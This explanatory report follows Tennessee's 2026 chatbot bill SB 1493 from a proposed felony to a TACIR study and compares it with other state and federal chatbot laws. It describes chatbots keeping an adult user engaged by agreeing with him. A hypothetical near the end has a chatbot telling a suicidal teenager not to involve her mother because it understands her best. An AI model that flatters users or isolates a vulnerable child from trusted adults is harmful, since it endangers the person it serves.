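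Those conditions matter because a Tennessee committee can only recommend an amendment. The full chamber decides whether to adopt it on the bill's third and final consideration. The Senate committee's amendment, SA0915, was pending for a month until senators withdrew it on the floor on April 23, so it never took effect. The felony formally remained in the bill after the committee vote, until the last day of the session.

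Whether the seven senators were voting to create a felony depends on what amendment SA0915 would have changed, which is not established. Tracking sites list the amendment by number without summarizing it, and there are only two indirect clues to its content.

Four days after the vote, *Capitol Hill Update 3/28/2026*, a newsletter by Senator Paul Bailey (2026), described two AI measures that had advanced that week. The first required companies to be transparent about risks, which fits a different bill. The second, he wrote, would impose "serious penalties" on anyone who intentionally built AI to encourage violence, exploitation or other harm. He did not give a bill number, but SB 1493 is the most likely match.

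If Bailey meant SB 1493, some penalty probably survived the committee. His wording also differs from the filed bill in ways that may matter. The filed bill required knowledge, not intent, and he did not mention emotional support or companionship. But a newsletter is a poor guide to statutory language. Bailey may have been paraphrasing the bill's official description, which still described the original text, and he could also have called a large civil penalty "serious".

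The other clue is in Baker Donelson's *The 114th Tennessee General Assembly Adjourns Sine Die* (2026), a law firm's overview of the session. It describes a version of SB 1493 that legislators considered "at one point" and that differed greatly from the one Massey filed. That version would have:

- required a recurring disclaimer in any interaction with AI;
- required operators of AI systems to adopt a protocol for responding to users who mention suicidal thoughts;
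- barred operators from giving points or similar rewards to increase engagement, if they knew or should have known that the account holder was a minor;
- required operators to take reasonable measures to keep their systems from certain conduct and statements when dealing with minors;
- allowed civil penalties of up to $20 million.

This version regulated the companies that run chatbots instead of punishing the people who train them, as the original did. The Nashville start-up that builds a loving companion with only a system prompt might have escaped the felony, but it would clearly have been an operator under this version. The firm's description of this version includes no ban on companionship for adults and no prison sentence. But the largest penalty would have been about 57 times the $350,000 that a jury could have fined a corporation for the felony. This version's "should have known"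 standard is also easier to prove than the original's "knowingly".

The rule on rewards addresses Paul Hebert's complaint that companies design chatbots to hold people's attention more directly than anything in the original bill. It still would not have covered most of what he described, because he is an adult and ChatGPT kept him engaged by agreeing with him, not by awarding points.

A crisis protocol and reminders that the user is talking to software are also the kind of milder measures a judge would have expected Tennessee to try before banning emotional support. A disclaimer in "any interaction with AI" could have caused its own problems, because the original definition of AI was broad enough to include film recommendations. It is not established whether this version kept that definition either.

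Baker Donelson does not identify the amendment that contained these rules. If it was SA0915, the felony was effectively gone by March 24, even though the bill's text had not changed. If it was a later amendment, the committee may have approved a narrower felony first. Bailey's newsletter is slight evidence for the second possibility, because he described a penalty for designing harmful systems rather than duties for operating them, but the evidence overall is too thin to settle the question.

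### Seven amendments

By April 23 legislators had drafted seven amendments, three in the Senate and four in the House. Five of them never took effect.

| Amendment | Order | Content | What happened on April 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA0915 | Senate, first (from the Judiciary Committee) | Not established | Withdrawn |
| SA1070 | Senate, second | Not established | Withdrawn |
| SA1113 | Senate, third | A study by an AI advisory council, due December 31, 2026 | Adopted by the Senate, then replaced by the House |
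| HA1146 | House, first | Not established | Withdrawn |
| HA1207 | House, second | Not established | Withdrawn |
| HA1257 | House, third | Not established | Withdrawn |
| HA1260 | House, fourth | A study by TACIR, due January 31, 2027 | Adopted by both chambers |

At least one of the five withdrawn amendments presumably contained the regulatory version that Baker Donelson describes. More than one could have, because members often redraft an amendment to fix a detail and each chamber needs its own copy.

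Tennessee's legislative staff estimate a bill's cost to state and local governments in a fiscal note, and an important amendment's cost in a fiscal memo. FastDemocracy lists memos for SA0915, SA1070 and HA1207. BillTrack50's *TN SB1493* lists two for SA0915 alone. In early April, BillTrack50's *TN HB1455* listed only one of the two, so staff seem to have issued the second later, perhaps to correct the first. The sites don't give the memos' estimates, and the amounts are not established.

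### April 23

Both chambers had planned to vote on April 22 but moved the bill to April 23, the last day of the session. The Senate acted first. It withdrew its first two amendments, adopted SA1113, which removed the felony, and passed the bill 27 to 0.

SA1113 assigned the study to the Tennessee Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council. The council was to examine the safety concerns that AI and constant online access create for the state and its children, possible solutions, and how other states regulate the technology. It was to send recommendations for legislation to the two speakers and to the committees that handle commerce. A council of that name already existed, and five months earlier Hebert had told it about his experience with ChatGPT, so Legilist's statement that the amendment would "establish" the council may be a mistake in its summary.

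The House then substituted SB 1493 for HB 1455, withdrew three of its own amendments and adopted HA1260, which replaced the Senate's text with a study by TACIR. The final vote was 88 to 0. FastDemocracy also lists an unlabeled vote of 81 to 7, which must have taken place in the House because the Senate has only 33 members. The seven may have opposed an amendment or a motion to end debate.

Because the House had changed a bill the Senate had already passed, the Senate had to agree to the changes, a step called concurrence. It did so later the same day, by 26 votes to 4. If the Senate had refused, the House could have backed down or the chambers could have appointed a committee to negotiate, but they were about to adjourn for the year. Unfinished bills do not carry over to the new General Assembly, which convenes on January 12, 2027, so in practice the senators had to accept the House's study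 or get nothing.

It is not clear why four senators voted no, because the published totals do not include names or reasons. The totals also do not show whether any senator supported the council's study but opposed TACIR's. Six of the 33 senators did not vote yes on the first bill, and all four later no votes could have come from those six. The four might have preferred the council, wanted a stronger bill, or thought a study was a waste of money. The recordings of that day's Senate session, which run nearly eight hours, are the most likely place to find an explanation.

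The council's report would have reached legislators before the new session began, while TACIR's is due almost three weeks into it. TACIR must send its report to the governor as well as the two speakers. According to Baker Donelson, Tennessee will have a new governor and a new Senate speaker in January 2027, so two of the report's three recipients will be new to their jobs.

The bill went to the governor on May 11. He signed it on May 22, and it took effect the same day.

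### Why the felony was dropped

TACIR does not explain in its account of the bill why the proposed felony became a study, and Massey and Littleton do not appear to have explained it publicly either. Several explanations are plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Some evidence suggests that cost was a reason the bill became a study. Baker Donelson reports that slow revenue growth left legislators little money for new ideas in a budget of just over $58 billion. They moved $14 million from technology and AI projects to help pay for Medicaid patients' care. The fiscal memos show that staff estimated the cost of several versions of SB 1493. The regulatory version could have required the state to pay for investigators and lawyers, while TACIR could do a study with its existing staff.

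The bill's route through the committees is evidence against this. A bill that would cost the state a substantial amount normally has to pass through the finance committee in each chamber, but both judiciary committees sent this one directly to the committee that schedules floor votes. That suggests the versions they approved were not expected to cost much, although a later amendment may have been expensive. The estimated cost of the felony itself might have been low, since estimates of prison costs depend on how many convictions staff expect, and they would have had no past cases to go on.

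The industry probably opposes bills like SB 1493, but its opposition to this one is undocumented. On March 23, the day before the Senate committee voted, NetChoice (2026), a trade association for large internet companies, sent the committee testimony against another AI bill, SB 2171, calling its requirements "sweeping, vague, and unworkable". NetChoice would probably have disliked a felony for training chatbots or penalties of $20 million at least as much. The testimony shows that the industry was lobbying the committee that week, but not that it asked the committee to change SB 1493.

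The evidence for federal pressure is also indirect, because nobody has reported a White House review of SB 1493. StateScoop (2026), a news site covering state government technology, reported that another bill, SB 2171, had become much narrower after a White House review, citing an analyst who told a state advisory council about it. The administration was therefore paying attention to AI bills in Nashville. Four days before the Senate committee's vote, the White House had also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Legislators who had just seen SB 2171 narrowed after a federal review could well have expected the same for SB 1493.

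There is better evidence that legislators doubted the felony itself. On March 9, two weeks before the committee vote, the Senate passed a separate bill on coercing people into suicide. As filed, that bill would have made it a Class D felony for the owner of an AI system to negligently make it available to a person whom it then drove to suicide. LegiList's *SB 1815* reports that the Senate removed this crime before passing the bill. It was narrower than the crime in SB 1493, required an actual suicide or attempt, and carried a far shorter sentence. If senators would not accept that crime, they had little reason to accept 15 years for training a chatbot to console people.

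The regulatory version of SB 1493 fits this explanation. It replaced the ban on training with disclaimers, a crisis protocol and rules for minors, which addressed several objections critics had raised since December. A shortage of money would be an unlikely reason for those changes. The critics may not have persuaded anyone, though, since legislative lawyers could have found the same problems themselves.

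The regulatory version also failed, which doubts about the felony do not explain. Most likely, the two chambers ran out of time to agree on its text. The House committee did not finish with the bill until nine days before adjournment, and legislators were still replacing amendments on the last day. They also turned another chatbot bill, on access by minors, into a TACIR study. Because the two bills had different contents but ended the same way, a general decision to wait is a more likely cause than a flaw in either one. Cost, lobbying or federal policy could have led to that decision, but the votes are not enough to determine which.

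### Reports that the felony had passed

In the spring, a widely shared online post said that a Senate committee had approved the felony 7 to 0. The count was correct, but the post omitted that the committee had recommended the bill with an amendment and that its vote did not make anything law. Readers could easily have concluded that Tennessee was close to imprisoning chatbot developers, when the committee may already have voted to replace the felony. Others went further, including Belmont University students who reported in March that the bill had passed.

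The way Tennessee describes its bills made these mistakes easy. Each bill has a formal caption that must state its subject. The caption of *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026) says only that the bill amends four titles of the state code "relative to artificial intelligence". Amendments have to stay within the caption, so legislators often write it broadly to let them replace the whole text later. This caption was broad enough for a felony, consumer rules or a study, and it never changed. Even the enacted version nominally amends Title 39, the criminal code, although it creates no crime.

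The legislature also publishes a one-sentence description of each bill. For SB 1493, it began "As introduced, creates a Class A felony offense". "As introduced" means that the description covers the original text, but the words are easy to miss, and the description stayed the same as legislators amended the bill. The legislature published a new description, beginning "As enacted", only after the bill became law. It states that the bill requires a study by TACIR.

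Tracking sites copied the old description and placed it next to automatic updates on the bill's progress. Bill Sponsor's *Tennessee Senate Bill 1493* showed the felony alongside "Passed House on Jan 14, 2026". The bill had only received second consideration that day, the routine step before committee work. The same page marked the committee's recommendation as "Passed on March 24, 2026".

The problem got worse once the bill had actually passed. In May, after both chambers had approved the study, BillTrack50 still carried the felony description and an AI-written summary saying that the law "is set to take effect on July 1, 2026". LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB1493* gives May 22 as the date of passage and discusses how the threat of a Class A felony could discourage developers. PolicyRisk's *Tennessee SB 1493* labels the bill "Passed" and files it under "Criminal Offenses". The site's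 page for HB 1455, the House copy, lists that bill as "In Committee" because the House never voted on it after substituting the Senate version.

Legilist has the correct information but in a confusing order. Its page lists the bill as enacted, and its summary opens with "This bill creates a Class A felony offense" and then describes the eight prohibited aims, the damages and the injunctions. The study appears only at the end, so a reader who stops early would believe that Tennessee had made it a crime to train a chatbot to be someone's friend.

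## What other chatbot bills did in Tennessee and elsewhere in 2026

Tennessee legislators considered four other bills in the 2026 session that dealt with some of the same harms as SB 1493. Only one of them imposed a new legal restriction on AI companies, and it concerns advertising.

| Bill | Who had to comply | What it required | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1580 | Anyone who develops or deploys AI | Not to present it to the public as a qualified mental health professional | Up to $5,000 per violation; private lawsuits | In force since July 1, 2026 |
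| SB 1700, as filed | Operators of companion chatbots; developers and deployers of AI | No companion chatbots for minors if capable of listed harms; disclaimers; a crisis protocol | Up to $25,000 per violation; private lawsuits | Became a second TACIR study |
| SB 2171, as amended on April 7 | Companies with large consumer chatbots | Child safety plans and incident reports | Up to $50,000 per violation | House version passed 94 to 0; died in the Senate |
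| SB 1815, as filed | Individuals, and owners of AI systems | Not to encourage the suicide of someone who has disclosed an intent to die | Class D felony | Senate removed the part on AI |

### Calling a chatbot a therapist

Governor Bill Lee signed SB 1580 on April 1, and it took effect on July 1 as Public Chapter 647. LexBlog (2026) quotes its one operative sentence, under which no one who develops or deploys an AI system may "advertise or represent to the public" that the system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. Existing Tennessee law defines that term to cover psychiatrists, psychologists, professional counselors and several other licensed groups. A company that breaks the rule commits an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection act.

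Unlike SB 1493, SB 1580 does not restrict how chatbots are trained. A start-up can probably still sell a chatbot that talks people through panic attacks, as long as it calls the product something like a wellness coach.

At a committee hearing, Senator Bo Watson worried that the words "develops or deploys" would cover developers separately and stifle innovation. The law does apply to developers, but each company seems to be responsible only for its own claims, so a laboratory that publishes a general model would not break the law if a stranger downloaded the model and marketed it as a counselor. The same laboratory's legal position under the felony bill was much less certain.

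The outcome is less clear when the chatbot itself makes the claim, as Megan Garcia alleged in her suit over her son's death. A Tennessee plaintiff could argue that a company makes representations through its product, but a private reply to one user is hard to describe as a representation "to the public".

Healthcare Law Insights (2026) called SB 1580 "more measured" than the felony bill because it targets misleading statements, which courts and regulators already know how to handle. That is fair, but the law does not address harm from a chatbot that is accurately described.

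### The CHAT Act

Two Democrats, Senator Raumesh Akbari and Representative Harold Love Jr., sponsored SB 1700, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act*. As filed, the bill defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unsolicited questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A product had to do all three. This test was narrower than SB 1493's, which depended on whether a chatbot could meet a user's social needs.

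The bill prohibited operators from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "capable of" any of seven things, including encouraging self-harm, urging the child to keep secrets or withdraw from trusted people, and putting validation of the child ahead of the child's safety. Because a persistent user can get almost any language model to produce a bad reply, the "capable of" standard would have come close to banning companion chatbots for children.

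California's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of similar harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, warning that it could unintentionally become a total ban for minors. The Tennessee bill did not include even the qualifier "foreseeably".

Other parts of SB 1700 were also too broad. Its disclaimer rule applied to any "artificial intelligence system", not only chatbots, so a film recommendation service might have had to tell viewers every 30 minutes that it was not human. Companies would also have had to report to the attorney general each quarter how often their chatbots had provided information about suicide, and that count would have included help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

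The bill did cover some conduct that the felony would have missed. It imposed duties on operators and deployers as well as developers, so the Nashville start-up that built a companion with only a system prompt would have had to comply. It also required a protocol for detecting suicidal statements by users of any age and referring those users to a crisis service.

Senator Paul Bailey's amendment replaced all of this with a TACIR study. The State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the amended bill on April 14 and that its House version went to the speakers for signature a week later. Watson had proposed a separate amendment to remove the study's deadline, but the list mentions only Bailey's amendment in the version the Senate passed.

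### The White House and SB 2171

SB 2171, sponsored by Republican Senator Ken Yager, began as a broader attempt to regulate large AI companies. It would have required them to publish plans for reducing "catastrophic risks", meaning harm to large numbers of people, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). If minors were likely to use a company's chatbots, the company would also have had to publish plans for protecting those minors from physical harm and emotional distress. The bill did not prescribe how companies should train their models.

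Yager told a Senate committee on April 7 that he had amended the bill "at the suggestion of the White House". A phone call that morning had led to some portions being deleted, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* also quotes him on the call. Yager said the bill no longer regulated a company merely for developing advanced AI and now covered "only chatbots."

Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026) is an AI-written summary of the hearing and may contain mistakes. It describes a bill limited to chatbot services with more than a million active users and at least $25 million in revenue. Those services would have had to report critical incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. According to the summary, the committee approved the amended bill 6 to 3.

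Some people familiar with the talks told Axios that White House officials had pressed legislators in Tennessee and Nebraska to weaken or abandon their bills. A White House official replied that the administration was "eager to work with partners" who would help carry out its AI policy. Another source described the calls as part of wider conversations with the states. Yager's statements show that the White House asked for changes and got them, but not whether it made any threats.

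The administration had been blunter about a Republican bill in Utah requiring safety and child-protection plans. In a February letter quoted in a separate Axios *Scoop*, it called the bill "unfixable" and said it was "categorically opposed". It seems to have considered the Tennessee bill fixable, perhaps because removing the duties on advanced AI left a bill mainly about child safety.

The trade association NetChoice opposed the bill throughout. In testimony dated April 6, it argued that forcing companies to publish safety plans would compel speech, because such plans express a company's judgment as well as facts. It also warned that Tennessee could have to defend the law against the US Justice Department, and advised waiting for federal rules.

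NetChoice's argument about small businesses is weaker. It described a Nashville health start-up with a dozen employees and $3 million in seed funding that would have to hire outside auditors. But according to other NetChoice testimony against the bill, the bill's chatbot duties applied only to operators above a revenue and user threshold. A start-up that size would be very unlikely to reach the $25 million revenue threshold. NetChoice's point about indirect effects is stronger, because a large provider could switch off features in Tennessee that small businesses rely on.

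The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill conflicted with federal policy. Andrew Doris of the nonprofit Secure AI Project told Tennessee's AI Advisory Council that the bill fell within the White House's exceptions for child safety, StateScoop reported. NetChoice answered that the exception in the White House's March recommendations covers only general laws protecting children, such as bans on exploitation and fraud, not rules written for chatbots. NetChoice's reading fits those recommendations better, though Doris's better fits the child-safety exception in the December executive order. Neither document could have invalidated the bill by itself.

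On April 15, the Senate sent SB 2171 back to its Commerce and Labor Committee. The House passed its own version, HB 1898, by 94 votes to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The Senate gave that version a routine first consideration on April 20 but took no further action before adjourning on April 23. The reason the bill stalled is not established, but federal objections alone do not explain it, because the committee had already adopted the White House's changes.

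### The coercive suicide bill

SB 1815, sponsored by Bailey, originally created two versions of the same Class D felony. One applied to anyone who intentionally encouraged a person to attempt suicide soon, knowing that the person had expressed an intent to do so, and the other to the owner of an AI system that did the same. According to LegiList's summary, an owner could be convicted only if the user had told the system about the intent to die, the owner knew, or reasonably should have known, that the system could respond with encouragement, and the owner negligently let that person use it.

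This offence would have matched the families' lawsuits more closely than SB 1493 did. It would have covered a company that offered a chatbot despite knowing that its safeguards could fail, even if the company had trained the chatbot to do the opposite. It would not have covered ordinary sympathy. But negligence is a low standard for a felony, and every developer of a capable model knows that the model could produce a terrible reply. A jury would have had to decide whether the company had done enough testing and monitoring, and a first offender found guilty would have faced a sentence of two to four years.

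On March 9, the Senate removed the offence for AI owners and kept the offence for people, which would partly fill the gap left by the Berkebile case. On March 18, the bill was waiting in the House for a decision on the budget. The State of Tennessee includes the bill in an April 27 list of tracked and passed bills. That list also includes SB 2171, which never passed the Senate, so the bill's inclusion does not show whether the remaining offence became law.

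### California and New York

Legislators in 37 states had introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026 by November, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The think tank's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counts five states that passed chatbot laws in 2025. The tracker's August edition (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists eleven more laws signed in 2026, in Republican states such as Georgia and Idaho and Democratic states such as Oregon and Washington.

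Many of these laws require regular reminders that a chatbot is not human. Washington and Georgia require them every three hours for all users and every hour for minors. Oregon requires companies to tell everyone that the chatbot is not human and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. McQue reported in September that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. The definition of a companion chatbot is an obvious place to put such an exemption.

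Tennessee's drafters took their definition of a chatbot from California's SB 243, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), the law applies to operators of companion chatbots whether or not they trained the model. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must give a reminder every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

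On September 10, Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaced California's rules for minors with much more detailed ones. The bill, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, had passed the two chambers 39 to 0 and 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Adam's parents supported it, and so did OpenAI, which they are suing over his death. The company said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools," according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

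GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the law. An operator must determine users' ages or apply the protections for children to everyone. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and take measures to reduce them. By default, a child can chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not use earlier conversations to shape later ones. The memory rule is somewhat more flexible for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these defaults.

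The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behavior with child users. Several resemble the eight aims in Tennessee's original bill. These include encouraging self-harm, claiming to be human or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, and discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about a health or safety concern.

The closest comparison to Tennessee's clause on emotional support is California's requirement that operators try to stop a chatbot from "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". A chatbot can therefore comfort a child but should not encourage dependence. That distinction may be hard to make in a long conversation, but it at least separates a kind sentence from the pattern of dependence that worries clinicians and parents.

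When an operator determines that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If the operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but he leaves out the crisis-line option.

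SB 1119 also appears to leave a gap in the first half of 2027. It repeals the old rules for known minors, and California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, but the main replacement rules do not start until July 1, 2027. During those six months, operators would still need a general crisis protocol, but the companion chatbot laws would not require the three-hour reminders or the measures against sexual images.

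New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. It applies to users of all ages, with no separate limits for children. It requires a crisis protocol and a notice that the user is not talking to a human, given at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 a day, but the law does not give users a right to sue.

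| | California SB 243 | Adam's Law (SB 1119) | New York companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | If users might be misled; always for known minors | Repeated notices to children | At the start and every three hours, for everyone |
| Crisis response | Published protocol and referrals | Referral, plus a direct crisis connection or parental notice for imminent threats | Protocol and referrals |
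| Limits for minors | Break reminders; measures against sexual images | Limits on time, memory and listed behavior | None specifically for minors |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents, for actual damages | Attorney general |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; rules for minors due to be replaced | Signed; most duties start July 1, 2027 | In force |

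A private plaintiff would usually recover far less under California's Adam's Law than the $150,000 in liquidated damages that Tennessee's original bill offered. Adam's Law sets no minimum award, and a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. One negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could therefore bring a penalty of up to $500 million.

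### Criminal penalties and the GUARD Act

Few chatbot proposals involve criminal charges against the companies, which may be why the tracker's only enforcement categories are attorney general action and private lawsuits. The main exception outside Tennessee is the GUARD Act, a federal bill that Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced with Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal in October 2025.

The bill would keep AI companions from anyone under 18 and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. It would also create criminal offences. As introduced, the first covered anyone who designed, developed or offered a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it risked drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. The second required the same mental state and covered chatbots that encourage suicide, self-harm or imminent violence.

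| | Original SB 1493 | SB 1815, as filed, for AI owners | GUARD Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Knowledge | Negligence, where the owner knew or should have known of the danger | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Who was protected | Everyone | People who told the system they intended to die | Minors from sexual content; everyone from encouragement of suicide or violence |
| Maximum for a first offender | 25 years in prison, plus a fine | 4 years in prison, plus a fine | $100,000 fine per offence |
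| Status in December 2026 | Replaced by a study | Removed by the Senate | Not enacted |

The difference in mental state matters for a company that trains its chatbot to help suicidal users but knows its safeguards fail in long conversations. The company would probably not have violated SB 1493, but under the GUARD Act a prosecutor could argue that it recklessly disregarded the failures. The federal bill would also apply to a start-up that built its companion with only a system prompt, because a company could violate it by offering a chatbot without training one. Neither company would commit a crime under the federal bill merely by providing emotional support.

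The proposed penalty is far lighter, though. Engineers would not face prison under these provisions, and a $100,000 fine would matter little to OpenAI or Google unless prosecutors could charge many offences.

Before a Judiciary Committee session scheduled for April 30, 2026, parents including Garcia and the Raines urged senators to advance the bill. According to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, they wrote a letter criticizing alternatives that offered only "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". One such alternative was the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz had just introduced and OpenAI had welcomed. It would require family accounts and parental controls.

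On June 29 the U.S. House passed a package of child-safety measures called the KIDS Act. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with Senate bills left its future unclear. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had joined other attorneys general in opposing the package, saying it would override state laws on harms to children, including those involving chatbots (Tennessee Attorney General, 2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

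The GUARD Act does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Some senators hoped to pass online safety measures as part of the annual defense bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a measure in the Senate's version, but it concerns lawsuits over child sexual exploitation on online platforms, not a ban on AI companions.

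### One late-night conversation

Suppose Ana, who is 15 and gave her real age when she signed up, starts writing to a general-purpose chatbot at 10:30 p.m. after a fight with her friends. At midnight she writes that she doesn't want to be alive. The chatbot says it is sorry, asks if she is safe, gives her the number for the 988 crisis line and suggests waking her mother. At 1:15 a.m. its safeguards fail, and it tells her she doesn't need to involve her mother because it understands her better than anyone. She stops writing at 1:45. Her family later pays $6,000 for therapy.

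The company trained the assistant to be sympathetic and to direct people in danger to a crisis line. It has never advertised the assistant as a therapist.

If Tennessee had passed the original bill, and the company had done this training in the state after July 1, 2026, the midnight reply would have been the prosecutor's best evidence because it is emotional support, which the company knowingly trained the assistant to give. The reply at 1:15 is much worse, but the company had not trained the assistant to isolate anyone from her family. Ana's age would not have affected whether the training was a crime. Her mother could have sued on her behalf and, if the court found a violation and accepted that it had aggrieved Ana, chosen $150,000 in liquidated damages instead of the $6,000 in therapy bills.

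If Ana lives in Fresno and the conversation takes place in December 2026, California's SB 243 applies to the company that offers the assistant, assuming the assistant counts as a companion chatbot. The company must tell her that she is talking to AI and remind her at 1:30 a.m. to take a break. The law requires the midnight referral. The reply at 1:15 may not violate the law, because the crisis protocol covers content about suicide and self-harm, and the reply doesn't clearly contain any. If the company missed the 1:30 reminder, it would violate the law, but her family would struggle to prove that the missed reminder caused an injury, since the harmful reply came first.

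Starting in July 2027, Adam's Law would change the result. By default, the session would have to end at 11:30 p.m., but the law sets no minimum break between sessions, so Ana could start another. If a "day" means a calendar day, she could stay within the daily limit, with up to 90 minutes before midnight and 105 minutes after. If the company determined at midnight that the threat was credible and imminent, displaying the 988 number would probably not be enough. The company would have to notify a linked parent or give her a direct connection to a crisis line.

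The chatbot's sympathy at midnight would be lawful. At 1:15, though, it discouraged a child from confiding in an adult and claimed a special understanding of her, and the company must take reasonable measures to prevent both. One failure would not prove that its measures were unreasonable, but records showing that it knew about similar failures and did little might prove it. Her family could then recover the cost of the therapy and possibly damages for serious emotional distress.

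If Ana is back in Nashville, the family has no claim under SB 1580 based on these facts, because the company never presented the assistant as a mental health professional. If its advertisements had promised "a licensed therapist in your pocket", they alone would have broken the law, however good the chatbot's replies were, and the company could have faced a penalty of up to $5,000. To recover the $6,000, the family would have had to connect that loss to the advertisement, not just to what the chatbot wrote at 1:15.

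## The state study and the evidence on emotional support from chatbots

Public Chapter 1066 referred the question of chatbot safety to TACIR, which mostly advises the legislature on the work and finances of state and local government. TACIR's *Minutes of the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations* (2026), from its February meeting, list 25 members. Ten are state legislators, and most of the others hold city, county or state office. At that meeting, the commission discussed payments from the Tennessee Valley Authority, juvenile detention, homelessness and real estate fraud.

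Research staff, not the members, write the reports. They interview the people concerned, draft recommendations, present them at one meeting for comment and return to a later one for approval. Recommendations can change during this process. In February the members amended one on homelessness to name agencies that should sit on a new council. Staff also offered a narrower version of a recommendation on real estate fraud after a county records office and others responded to the draft. Chatbot companies and child-safety groups will have similar chances to object. The legislature doesn't have to follow TACIR's recommendations.

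### Ken Yager's two bills

TACIR's chairman, Senator Ken Yager, sponsored SB 2171, the bill on child safety plans that stalled when it went back to committee on April 15. PolicyRisk also lists him as the only Senate co-sponsor of SB 1493. He probably joined that bill late, since the Senate's record shows sponsors being added only once, on April 20, three days before the bill became a study. His co-sponsorship is therefore weak evidence that he wanted prison terms for chatbot developers, and SB 2171 is a better guide to what he favors.

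At least two other members have taken part in the same debate. Representative Harold Love Jr. sponsored the House version of SB 1700, which would have kept many companion chatbots from children. Senator Bo Watson worried that the law on chatbots posing as therapists would stifle innovation. The staff write the report, but all three members can vote on it.

### The research plan

The law requires TACIR to study seven topics, by Legilist's count, and to report to the governor and the two speakers by January 31, 2027. Neither Legilist nor TACIR's research plan lists the topics, so their wording is unconfirmed. According to the plan's summary of the assignment, TACIR is to describe the extent of the risks, determine how they arise from AI models and the way people use them, and identify the most effective and feasible ways to reduce them.

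The plan focuses more on children than the original bill did. It is titled "AI and Child Safety" and is meant to assess risks "especially for children and youth", whereas the felony did not depend on the user's age. Paul Hebert, who supported the bill after his own experience with ChatGPT, is an adult, and so were several of the people whose deaths led to suits against OpenAI. A study that concentrates on minors could produce good rules on age checks and parental notice without addressing cases involving adults.

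The plan also lists emotional dependency, rather than emotional support in general, among the problems with chatbots. This is close to the distinction in California's Adam's Law, and the narrower focus makes the study more useful than one that began from the bill's wording. But the plan describes the felony as covering training that "might cause one of several harms" and gives encouraging suicide as its example. The bill actually prohibited training toward listed aims, some of them harmless, and the plan's description omits that training a chatbot to console people would have been a felony.

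Staff intend to interview the sponsors, AI researchers, companies that build or run chatbots, clinicians, school counselors, child-safety advocates, prosecutors, the attorney general's office and officials from states that have passed similar measures. The list omits adults who use companion chatbots and families who have sued over a death, though staff can add them. Staff will also review federal law, where the plan makes a potentially important mistake. It says President Trump's December 2025 executive order exempts state child-safety protections, but that exemption covers only the bill that officials were to draft for Congress.

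TACIR (2026) put new research plans on the agenda for its June 18 meeting, and *June 2026* (2026), TACIR's list of papers for that meeting, includes two plans on AI. The second is for the study that grew out of SB 1700. The same five researchers will start collecting evidence for it in January 2027 and seek approval in January 2028. TACIR says the study will consider economic effects as well as "legal and constitutional limitations". Its interview list adds chambers of commerce and Tennessee businesses that use chatbots, and omits clinicians. The order of the two studies is awkward because TACIR could recommend restrictions on chatbots a year before it finishes examining whether the state may impose them.

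The plan for the first study called for evidence-gathering from May to July, a panel discussion at the summer meeting, draft recommendations in September, and writing in October and November. Staff would then present a draft at the fall meeting and a final report in January. *Commission Meetings*, a notice on TACIR's website, lists the next meeting for December 17, 2026. Staff will most likely present the draft then, since the plan scheduled writing through the end of November. Anyone who wants to comment there must ask at least 24 hours ahead.

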